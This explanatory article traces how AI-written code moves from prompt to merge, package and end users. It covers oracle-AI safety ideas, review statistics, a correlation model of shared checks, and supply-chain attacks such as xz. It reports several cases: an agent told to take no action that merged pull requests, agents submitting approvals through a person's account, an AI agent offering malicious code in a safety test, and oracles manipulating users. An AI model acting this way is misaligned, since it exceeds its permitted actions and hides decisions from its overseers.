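# How AI-written code spreads after it is merged into shared software

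## From an AI's answer to software that other people run

AI-written code is code that a language model produces from instructions in ordinary language. Much of it ends up in shared software: libraries that other programmers build on, products that companies sell, and the build pipelines that test and assemble programs automatically. It then runs on the machines of people who never saw it and mostly do not know it exists. Human-written code has always spread this way. AI authorship raises a question about control, because people are often reassured that AI systems only propose and a person decides. In shared software, a person may decide only once, when a project accepts the change, and the code then runs many times in many places.

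### The oracle proposal

AI safety researchers worked out an earlier version of that reassurance. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "oracle AI", which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They had in mind a machine far more intelligent than people, with goals that might be flawed. They judged that making such a machine safe in general was proving harder than expected, so they looked at restricting what it can do. The system answers, a person reads the answer, and only the person acts. LessWrong, a web forum devoted to such questions, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in its *Oracle AI* entry. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) later compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and the "sovereign", which pursues broad aims in the world without further orders.

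*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. This makes the idea appealing, because a user can stop a bad suggestion by turning it down.

These writers all thought that risks remained. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and they spent much of their discussion on ways the arrangement could fail, such as the machine persuading its keepers to do what it wants. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites them for the blunter claim that isolating an AI as an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with its users' aims. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expected most oracles to have a motive for using their answers to manipulate users. They proposed two designs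 to counter this. A "counterfactual" oracle chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it, so it has no reason to manipulate a reader. A "low-bandwidth" oracle can transmit only a small amount of information. *Robust Computer Algebra* lists similar precautions, including allowing only yes-or-no answers and resetting the system after every question. It also warns that some answers from specialised oracles may be so hard to verify that the user carries out a plan without knowing it.

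For code, the warning about verification matters most. The oracle papers dealt with hypothetical superintelligent machines, while the faults of present coding assistants are mostly plain mistakes, so the arguments about motive apply only loosely. The structure still applies well, because any safety in the arrangement comes from the person in the middle. *Human mediation* means that a person makes a decision between an AI's output and an effect of that output in the world. The person need not decide well, or even understand the output. One decision may also cover any number of effects, and with code that number can become very large.

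### Why code is an unusual answer

Most answers have no effect until a reader acts on them. Someone reading a page of legal advice can follow half of it, ignore it, or show it to a friend who knows better. When the answer is a program, a person decides to run it, and the computer then carries out the code without anyone reading it again. The same is true of later runs, including any that someone has scheduled to start automatically.

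Suppose a woman's disk is full and she asks an AI assistant for help. The assistant replies that old log files, which are programs' records of their own activity, are usually safe to delete. She opens the folder, notices that one of the files is her accounts, and deletes the others. This is very nearly the oracle's arrangement, because she decided on every deletion before it happened.

Now suppose she asks for a script, a short program that does the deleting for her. She glances at it and runs it. Her one decision covers every deletion, including the accounts. If she keeps the script, that decision also covers next month's deletions, including files that did not exist when she looked at the script. She still mediates between the AI's answer and its effects, because she asked for the script, had it in front of her, and ran it on her own files, but she does so less than before.

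Or suppose she asks for nothing and just uses a photo program. An AI drafted a clean-up routine for that program, and an engineer at the company approved it. The program updates itself overnight and clears her folder. The engineer made that decision knowing nothing of her folder, and she last made a relevant decision some years ago, when she installed the program. Most software that people use changes in roughly this way, whoever writes it.

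Reading the code beforehand helps less than one might hope, because a program contains instructions for situations that have not arisen yet, and the reader has to imagine when each line will run. This is harder when there is a lot of code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written changes in public projects, describes a compiler (a program that translates program text into machine instructions) in one of Anthropic's public repositories. Claude, the company's AI model, is listed as the top contributor, with 3,957 recorded changes and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks. That is far more output than a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI limited to short answers, would produce. Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that people thoroughly review all code arriving at such a rate.

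A human colleague's script would also delete the accounts, and a human engineer's clean-up routine would also arrive overnight. But at least one person would have thought about each line and could answer questions about it. When an AI writes the code, the person who approves it may be the first human to see it, and if that person skims, the code can be merged without anyone having read it carefully.

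Programmers used to use AI more like an oracle, a system that only answers questions, than they do now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a chatbot period, from 2023 to 2025, in which its staff had a model generate short pieces of code and copied each one into a text editor themselves. In 2025 Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and by 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands as they go) could hand hours of work to other agents. People no longer have to copy the code in, so their decisions about it now tend to come later and cover more of it at once.

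### One small change, from prompt to user

Liu and colleagues describe a change that GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from the software-hosting site GitHub, made to librealsense, the software library for Intel's depth cameras. Copilot replaced a number in the code with a name, DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC, which stands for the seconds a program waits while a camera starts up. Programmers like such names because they explain what a number is for, but Copilot never defined this one. Python, the language of the file, looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so a file with this fault loads normally and then stops with an error. The fault stayed in the project for more than three weeks, until a maintainer added the missing definition and set the value to 3.

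Judging by its file name, this was a test script for measuring camera performance, and the cameras' owners probably never ran it. The same mistake could reach users if it were in the main code of a similar camera library, in the routine that restarts a camera after a lost connection.

The path starts with a *prompt*, the instruction given to an AI agent. For example, a programmer might ask the agent to replace the bare numbers in a file with named constants. A person usually writes the prompt, but another agent can also write it. The agent edits the file and saves the result as a *commit*, a recorded change in the project's history, without anyone needing to watch.

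Next the agent opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code that others can inspect before anyone accepts it. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes the finished change reaching the review queue before any human has touched it. Automated tests run on the change, and a second AI may read it too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. In the imagined case, all the tests pass because none of them checks what happens when a camera is unplugged, and the project does not use a tool that scans for undefined names.

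Then a *maintainer*, a person with the right to accept changes and publish new versions, compares the old text with the new, finds the new text tidier, and accepts it. This step, called the *merge*, makes the change part of the project's main code. A person usually does it, and it is usually what people mean when they speak of human control over AI-written code. It is less clear whether it counts as mediation for everyone who receives the code later.

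So far the change exists only in the project's own code. To distribute it, the project publishes a *package*, a numbered copy that other programs can install, in a *registry*, a public store of packages such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A maintainer may do this by hand, but many projects have automated it, and in those the last human decision about publishing was made when somebody set up the automation. These registries are large. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) counts 840,419 JavaScript projects published as npm packages.

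A firm that makes software for measuring parcels uses the camera library instead of writing its own. The library is then a *dependency* of the measuring software, and the measuring software is a *dependent* of the library. A courier company that builds its pricing system on the measuring software also installs the camera library, without having picked it. For the courier, the library is a *transitive dependency*, a dependency of a dependency. Somebody at the measuring firm chose the library, but the firm's settings determine whether anybody chooses the new version. Some projects accept new versions automatically, and others keep the old one until a person updates it. In what Koren and colleagues call "vibe coding", a person may not make even the original choice. An AI agent builds the software from a description and can select and combine packages by itself, and the human developer may not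 know which ones went in.

The last technical step is *deployment*, which means putting the new version of a program onto the machines that run the live service. At some companies an engineer starts each deployment, while at others it starts automatically once the tests pass, which programmers call *continuous deployment*.

A customer at a counter asks the price of sending a parcel. The camera's cable is loose, so the library tries to restart the camera, reaches the undefined name, and the measuring software crashes. The customer is told that no price is available. He made no decision about the code, and the maintainer who did may never have heard of the courier. A crash is easy to notice. If the AI had defined the name with a wrong value, the cameras might have misbehaved only occasionally, and the fault could have spread just as far with much less chance of anyone tracing it.

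### How much new code comes from AI

AI now writes most of the new code at some of the largest developers. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's code as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, with all of it subject to engineers' approval. The newest figures for software at large come from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity on its platform. Rojas reports from it that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, some 110 million, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

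These percentages count different things. GitHub's figure covers first drafts of pull requests, not lines of code, and includes only the agents that GitHub can detect, so the true share is probably higher. Anthropic counts lines merged to production. Its leaders have quoted 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The same ambiguity existed in autumn 2025, when *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that the merged share was nearer 50%. Koren and colleagues cite two older figures that still circulate but are badly out of date: more than a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, and about 30% of Python functions from US contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

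AI agents seem to have spread more slowly in the software that others depend on most. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at a million repositories of critical open-source code and found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. The May figure is well below GitHub's overall figure for March, though the comparison is rough because the two counts use different methods.

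The amount of code accepted has grown along with the amount drafted. Projects on GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, compared with 402 million two years earlier. About 87% of the agents' proposals change several files, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent, which probably gives reviewers more to check. At Anthropic, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck.

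## What one approval decides, and for how many people

The maintainer of the imagined camera library accepted a faulty change that looked tidy and passed its tests. A pull request page shows the changed lines, a description of their purpose, any comments from other reviewers, and the automated test results, and this one did not mention a parcel counter with a loose cable.

### What the approver sees

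A determined reviewer could look up some of what the page leaves out, such as which programs already use the library, but the rest may not exist yet. The courier might adopt the measuring software next year, with settings nobody has chosen yet and cameras not yet on sale. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought of in advance. This is just as true of changes people write.

Reviewers do not always read everything the review page shows them. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup where a technical lead and two engineers build credit-analysis software largely through AI agents. Manji, the lead, asked the engineers how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of the agents' work. One answered 4 out of 5 and the other 3. The engineer who answered 3 explained that review agents read the change, run the tests and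 draft the review, and the engineer then checks the findings and decides. Both thought review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme inputs. One test passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on one engineer's own machine, a problem that someone reading only the changed lines might easily have missed. Two people answering their own manager are weak evidence about reviewers in general, but their answers give some idea of what an approval can involve.

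GitHub records an approval as an account, a version of the code, a verdict and a time. One engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody also fix a wrong figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the project without the fix.

Programmers say they hold AI-written changes to a higher standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each of them matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. Unclear ownership would lead 29.3% to pause an AI-written change and 14.6% a human-written one. These are survey answers, and actual behaviour may differ. The paper cites an experiment in which Singh and colleagues labelled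 code revisions as human or AI work and asked 385 developers whether to accept them. The label had no statistically supported effect, but the developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

### Who approves

In the public records, people carry out nearly all merges of agent-written code. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) followed 29,585 pull requests from opening to closing. They were made with five AI coding tools, mostly in mid-2025. Automated accounts carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24%, and a person had reviewed the change first in 33 of those cases.

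Often the person who merges is the one who set the agent to work. Using the same public dataset, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of the agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.63% for human-written changes. Programmers therefore often merge their own work even without agents, but someone who writes code by hand has at least thought it through once. About two thirds of the agents' pull requests in the dataset came from OpenAI's Codex, and their first recorded commit nearly always came from a person's account. A good part of the 77.51% is therefore probably programmers accepting what their own agent wrote.

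A pull request can be merged without a review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61.38% and only AI reviewers for nearly 23% more, which leaves 15.9% where a person visibly took part. Much of this low share is explained by which projects the pull requests went to. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because a maintainer may read it carefully and merge it without comment.

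In those shared projects, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, for example to fix a failing test, compared with 1.63% on human-written ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compares the two kinds within the same repositories, reports that a third party formally approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. In one of the projects, crewAI, a third party approved 31 of 283 agents' pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones. Once approved, both kinds merged at the same rate. Taken with the figures from Duma and colleagues, this suggests that people take part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as human ones but are less likely to approve them.

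Most of these records date from 2025, and AI systems have since begun to give approvals. According to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, where a project requires approvals, GitHub does not accept one from the person who assigned the task to its Copilot agent, so a second person has to review the code. Since September 2026, however, Copilot's reviewing tool can give a required approval. The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can limit it to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

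Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In March 2026 its review tool commented on changes but did not approve them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". By August the company reserved human review for regulated or truly critical code, according to its deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. He adds that the system logs the reasons for every automated approval and that people check a sample, weighted towards riskier changes. He also mentions that Intercom, a customer-service software firm, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically.

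Even where the rules require a second person's approval, the records may not show whether that person decided anything. At Bashi AI, from 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code (excluding routine ones by an update bot) had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, the only such approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, and kept no record of which were which. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried marks of an agent's work, so an agent had helped write it and an agent had submitted the approval, while GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work. Written instructions did not reliably stop agents from merging code. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

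This is one very small company, but its case shows a weakness in the larger counts. Chung and Hassan sorted accounts into human and automated mainly by account type and name, so merges that agents made through a person's ordinary account would have counted as human. They acknowledge that the logs record who executed a merge, not who decided on it. Their 0.24% therefore measures how often an automated account did the merging, and nobody knows how often a person made the decision.

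### What projects require

Projects have begun to write rules for contributors on the use of AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found 245 that had them. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, for a total of 281. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Only fifteen forbid AI for every kind of contribution.

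Permission to use AI usually comes with conditions. About two thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, meaning that the contributor must understand, review or test the code, or be able to answer questions about it. The policy of Rust Analyzer, a tool for Rust programmers, requires that a person understand what the AI produced. A few policies require less, and one project tells contributors that they don't need to understand every generated line. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% hold the contributor responsible for the result.

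The sample leans towards famous projects, and the search found no policy in most of the popular repositories. Maintainers also have few ways to check whether a contributor understood the code, other than asking. The most common countermeasure in the policies against low-quality AI work is to close the pull request with little or no review. Still, the policies show that many maintainers want a person to have understood the code before it reaches them, which would make their own approval the second human check instead of the first. The rules all cover dealings between contributors and the project. Hora and colleagues sorted the policies by six topics, none of which concerns the people who will eventually run the code.

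### One check for everyone

If every check is equally likely to miss a fault, having one maintainer check a change for everyone affects no more people on average than having each user check it separately. Suppose a library has N dependents, each of them one person for simplicity, and a faulty change comes up for approval. Let p be the *miss rate*, the probability that a check passes a faulty change. If one maintainer checks for everyone, all N people receive the fault with probability p, and otherwise nobody does, so the expected number of people affected is Np. If every user checks the change separately before installing it, each of them receives the fault with probability p, and the expected number is again Np.

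The results are spread very differently, though. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the expected number, and its square root is the standard deviation. A single yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). With one shared check, the number of people affected is N times one such outcome, so the variance is N²p(1 − p). With independent checks, the variances of the N outcomes add up to Np(1 − p).

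If there are 10,000 users and each check misses 1% of faulty changes, a faulty change reaches 100 people on average under both arrangements. With independent checks, the standard deviation is about 10, so a faulty change nearly always reaches between 70 and 130 people. With the shared check, the standard deviation is about 995, because 99% of faulty changes reach nobody and the other 1% reach all 10,000 users.

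Real checks lie in between, because people who check separately tend to miss the same things. Let ρ be the correlation between any two users' checks, running from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks that always agree. Each pair of users then adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs if each is counted in both orders. Adding these to the independent variance gives

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

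Setting ρ to 0 or 1 recovers the two earlier formulas. For 10,000 users and a 1% miss rate, the values in between are perhaps surprising:

| Correlation between checks (ρ) | Expected number affected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent checks) | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 315 |
| 1 (one shared check) | 100 | about 995 |

A correlation of only 0.01 between users makes the spread ten times as wide. Users who read the same release notes and run the same tests could easily be that correlated.

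AI can raise the correlation further. If 10,000 firms each had the same AI model examine an update, together they would have something close to one check. Monperrus (2026) warns in *The End of Code Review* that when models from one family both write and review code, the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the writer. To guard against missed faults in general, he suggests using several independent reviewing agents, possibly built on different models. Clinton says that several agents at Anthropic each look for one narrow kind of problem, and that they do not share blind spots. Dividing the work this way should widen the range of faults the agents look for. It is less clear that agents built on the same model would fail independently, and Clinton gives no measurement of whether they do.

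Each user's risk is 1% whether the checks are separate or shared, but the spread matters to anyone who has to deal with all the users at once. If a hundred couriers lose their cameras, customers can switch to other couriers, but they can't if every courier loses them on the same morning, and all the couriers will then want help from the same maintainer. Separate checks also let users warn each other, which the formulas leave out. If 10,000 people check independently and each misses 1% of faults, about 9,900 of them catch a given fault and any one of them can warn the rest, whereas a fault that a single shared check misses goes unnoticed until the code runs.

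A shared check has the advantage that a maintainer is usually much better at checking code than a user. Suppose that a program has 10,000 users, that the maintainer misses 1% of faulty changes, and that users checking for themselves would each miss 5%. A faulty change would then affect 100 people on average with the shared check and 500 with separate ones. Most users would miss far more than 5%, since they cannot read code. The shared check also saves labour, because one review takes half an hour and 10,000 separate reviews would take 5,000 hours.

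Users are best protected when both they and the maintainer check the code. If the users' checks are independent of the maintainer's and of each other's, a fault submitted for approval reaches five people on average. The maintainer would miss one such fault in a hundred, and about 500 people would then receive it. The average of five holds only if users notice different things from the maintainer, which they probably would not if both relied on the same tests.

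### Many approvals

Even a small chance of merging a fault adds up over the many changes a busy project reviews. If 2% of proposed changes are faulty and reviewers miss 30% of those, each proposal has a 0.6% chance of bringing a fault into the project. These rates are illustrative, and a later section covers measured ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 would be faulty and about six of those would get through. The chance that none gets through is 0.994 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.2%. A team with fairly careful reviewers should therefore expect to merge faults regularly, whoever writes the code.

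AI authorship matters here mainly because it increases the number of changes. Manji cites a report by Anthropic that it merges over 30,000 changes a day, which at the same made-up rates would mean about 180 faults a day. If the number of changes triples, a team has to cut either the share of changes that are faulty or the share of faulty changes that reviewers miss to a third to keep the number of merged faults steady. An ordinary improvement in quality can easily fall short of that. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of the new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. The company's engineers now aim to make each failure easy to contain and do not expect to keep the number of incidents flat.

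The miss rate may also rise, since the same reviewers have less time for each change. Monperrus thinks this makes mandatory human review of AI-written code pointless. In his view, such code looks plausible but contains errors that a person reading the changes cannot see, so reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. As agents write faster, the queue grows and reviewers hurry even more. He would have independent agents check the code and call in people for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result.

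His point about volume is hard to dispute. His claim that human review gives no real assurance has weaker support, because he relies on earlier studies and measures nothing new. The engineer at Bashi AI who ran a test five times found a fault that the automated checks had passed. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated review tools would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The main disagreement is over whether people notice faults that the agents miss. A reviewer adds little by only confirming the agents' findings but may add a lot by trying the code on real data.

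### Whether approval counts as mediation

A maintainer's approval fits the definition of human mediation because a person decides before the code takes effect. There are good arguments on both sides of the dispute over whether it gives people the control that the oracle proposal was meant to provide.

One side regards approval as ordinary delegation. Lift passengers do not inspect the cable. They rely on the engineers who designed it, the inspector who passed it and the owner who must maintain it, and nobody concludes that lifts have escaped human control. Software users likewise leave the checking to people who know more than they do, and judging by the arithmetic, they are usually right to. On this view, it should not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the code, as long as someone competent approved it and answers for it.

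The other side holds that mediation requires a person to be able to decide on each effect separately, as the person reading an oracle's answers could refuse each action before it happened. If one engineer approves an AI's code and it deletes files on 10,000 computers, one person's decision has affected 10,000 people. Those users had no part in the decision, and the engineer did not decide whether any particular file should be deleted.

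The two sides are partly talking about different things. Chung and Hassan separate *endorsement*, a clear acceptance of a particular change, from *accountability*, responsibility for the code afterwards. The lift argument is largely about accountability. The oracle argument is about preventing a bad effect, and a person can be fully responsible for an effect they couldn't have prevented. Accountability can also be limited, because most open-source licences offer the software without any warranty.

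The comparison with lifts is weakest in what the approver knows. The inspector examines a particular lift in the building where it is used, with its load limit on a plate, while a maintainer examines code that will run in places the maintainer has never heard of. In the earlier example of the photo program, the engineer knew what the clean-up routine did and the owner of the computer knew that her accounts were in the folder, but neither knew both. The oracle's reader knew both, at least in the simple cases, and so did the woman who deleted her files one by one. Approval works much as an inspection does for faults that show up everywhere, such as a program that fails to start, because the maintainer knows enough to judge them, but it is a much weaker safeguard against faults that depend on local circumstances.

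The user consented to something, but it isn't obvious what. She installed the program and perhaps agreed to automatic updates, and it would be strange to require her to approve each new line, since she couldn't understand it. Her agreement is reasonable if it is based on a belief that somebody competent decides what goes in. For 71 merges at Bashi AI, nobody can now establish whether a person decided. The courier's customer agreed to even less, because he never chose any of the software. Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that pedestrians don't consent to the design of other people's brakes either. But society deals with that through safety standards and liability, which have to exist before anyone can rely on them.

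A maintainer can undo a merge in the project's own code in a minute by restoring the old version, but some of its effects are harder to reverse. If a program gets a parcel's weight wrong, the courier can apologise and weigh it by hand. But nobody can call back private data once a program has sent it to a stranger, and deleted accounts can be restored only if there is a backup. Approval is therefore better protection where mistakes do little lasting damage, because reversing a change doesn't help people it has already harmed.

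The cases differ most in how much time people have to react. Someone reading an oracle's advice can consider it for a week, whereas the owner of the photo program was asleep. People inside a project can also have no time to react. In October 2026 one of Manji's agents merged seven linked pull requests into one another in 58 seconds, and for six of them the required tests on the combined code started at least eight minutes after the merge. Those merges went into working copies, and the finished change still needed a fresh human approval and a passing test before it entered the main code. These requirements restored the time to react that the agent's speed had removed. Users get a similar chance only if an update is delayed before it reaches them.

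By these four measures, the delegation argument is strong for ordinary faults that are obvious, do little lasting harm and appear slowly, but weak for a fault that stays hidden until it runs on one person's files overnight. The same approval can cover both kinds, and the maintainer often cannot tell in advance which she might be letting through.

### Outputs that people cannot check first

Everything so far assumes that a careful enough person could have caught the fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that this is false for some outputs. He reasoned that a very capable AI's plan is valuable because it draws on knowledge people lack, so people cannot work out all its consequences by reading it. If they could, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He concluded that people cannot rely on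 checking alone to safely use any AI output powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI.

He had in mind a machine that surpasses people, may be trying to fool them, and produces an output on which everything depends. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered him in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano thought the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development it is much easier to verify work than to produce it. Programmers see this all the time. A programmer may need days to find the cause of a crash but only seconds to confirm that the repaired program no longer crashes.

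That reply works best when the check is narrow. It is easy to confirm that one crash is gone, but no method can confirm for every program that a change does no harm anywhere. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Programmers work around this by writing code in restricted forms that are easier to analyse, or by having a computer check a mathematical proof that the code has some stated property. A proof covers only the stated property, so the camera library could be proven never to read the wrong part of memory and still give the wrong price for a parcel.

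Another reply is that people don't have to settle everything before they use a change. They can try it on a small scale, watch what happens and withdraw it if it goes wrong, which is how engineers handle most things too complicated to predict. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where people get no second chance after the first failure. That is true of very little software, and the maintainers of a faulty camera library, for example, can try again.

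Deliberate harm is harder to deal with, because the miss rate in the arithmetic covers accidental faults and is a poor guide to planned ones. An author who wants a fault to get through can look for one that this particular reviewer is likely to miss. In July 2026 a maintainer refused malicious code from an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

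## Publishing: what happens between the merge and the package

The maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code in July 2026 kept it out of a project's source. But most users install a package rather than the source, and a program usually makes that package from the source by following instructions that somebody approved long before. The package normally matches what the maintainer approved, but it can differ, and the person installing it has few ways to tell.

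### From merged source to uploaded package

Suppose the maintainer of the imagined camera library wants to release version 2.4. She marks the main code with that number, which starts a *workflow*, a file of instructions that the hosting site runs on one of its own computers whenever a certain event occurs. The workflow copies the source to that computer, downloads the tools and packages the build needs, and runs the build scripts, which turn the source into something a user can install. Depending on the language, the scripts may translate the code into machine instructions, combine hundreds of files into one, or generate files that nobody wrote by hand. Finally, they pack everything into an archive.

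To upload the archive, the workflow has to prove to the registry that it may publish under the library's name. It often uses a *token*, a long secret string that works like a password. Anyone who has the token can publish from any computer. The registry checks the token but not whether the archive matches the project's source.

Real workflows can be more complicated than this. Houwing (2025), in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, describes the workflow that published Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs. It published a full release when the team announced one, and a trial version of a single pull request when somebody asked for it. It also published an early version of the main code at 03:00 UTC from Tuesday to Saturday, without anyone deciding to publish each one.

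Workflows and build scripts are stored in the repository with the rest of the code, and an AI agent can write them too. A maintainer who merges a change to one of them is approving a step in every later release.

### Why the package can differ from the approved source

Compiled software doesn't look like its source, so unwanted differences between the two are hard to spot. A maintainer who reads only the source does not see what a build tool adds, what a downloaded package does during the build, or what someone with the publishing token uploads by hand.

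Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it made that program accept a secret password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the source, because the altered compiler would still add them when it compiled the clean source. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who use untrusted code.

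xz is a compression library that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, became a maintainer, and then published two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into some Linux servers. The harmful code was in compressed files disguised as test data. The instruction that unpacked it during the build appeared only in the published archive, so even a careful reader of the repository would not have found that instruction. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should have. Most stable Linux systems had not yet received the affected versions.

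Neither attack involved AI, and both would work equally well whether a person or an AI had written the legitimate source code. They matter here because both put malicious code outside the source that a maintainer approves.

One remedy is to let outsiders rebuild the package and compare the results, a practice called reproducible builds. A more common one is the *provenance attestation*, a signed statement of where and from what source a package was built. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that npm adopted it because users could inspect a package's files before installing it but could not tell from them where they had come from. The attestation links the package to the exact commit and the build steps. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, the registry adds its own statement when an authorised user publishes the package.

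GitHub compares this with an art historian tracing a painting's owners. The method's main limit for AI-written code is that even a complete attestation does not show who wrote the code, just as a complete list of owners may not show who painted the picture.

### What becomes of the authorship record

A project's version history contains information about who wrote the code. Each commit names an author and has a message, which a programmer or a coding tool can end with a line such as "Co-authored-by", followed by the name of an AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) lists this line and "Assisted-by" among the forms that projects commonly recommend. Some projects ask for more detail. For example, picoclaw asks contributors to place every pull request at one of three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. In their survey of AI policies, Hora and colleagues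 found that FreeCAD, a design program, asks for the disclosure in both the pull request description and the commit messages.

The record of AI authorship is often incomplete from the start. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) reports that most developers in its data acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing code. Fear of colleagues' reactions may partly explain this, though the fear seems exaggerated, since commits that explicitly credited AI drew only slightly more scrutiny and the study found no backlash.

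Some projects deliberately remove the record of AI authorship. The requests project, which maintains a widely used Python library for fetching web pages, accepts AI-assisted work but tells contributors to delete any AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". There is a decent argument for this rule, since a tag can look like an excuse and the project wants one person to answer for the code. But without the tags, nobody can later find the AI-written parts.

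The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued over the same trade-off. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces their AI policy to a 2025 maintainers' meeting and dates its publication to Linux 7.0. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, because only a human can legally certify this. Contributors should mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first had to include the tool's name and the model version.

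In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing those names with "LLM" (large language model). He argued that they gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, put the proposal up for discussion and added that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags before applying changes, which seemed to undermine the policy. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested recording what the model had helped with, such as design or tests.

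The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now calls for only "LLM" in the tag that marks AI help. This does little harm to accountability, because a named person has signed for the change. The missing detail matters more if one model turns out to make a particular mistake repeatedly, because kernel developers could list the changes that had AI help but could no longer use the tag to find the ones that model helped with.

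Many projects combine all the commits of a pull request into one when they accept it, which programmers call a squash merge. The combined commit often carries the name of the person who opened or merged the pull request, and the agent's name can be lost even if no one meant to remove it.

Any record that survives the merge is normally left behind at publication, since a package contains a project's files without their history. A user could follow a provenance attestation back to the source commit and read the history there. But the attestation points to the state of the whole project on the day of release, and the line that crashed the camera may have been added months earlier. The user would have to find the commit that last changed that line, and its message might be incomplete. The courier company from the earlier example would have to do this for a library it never knowingly installed.

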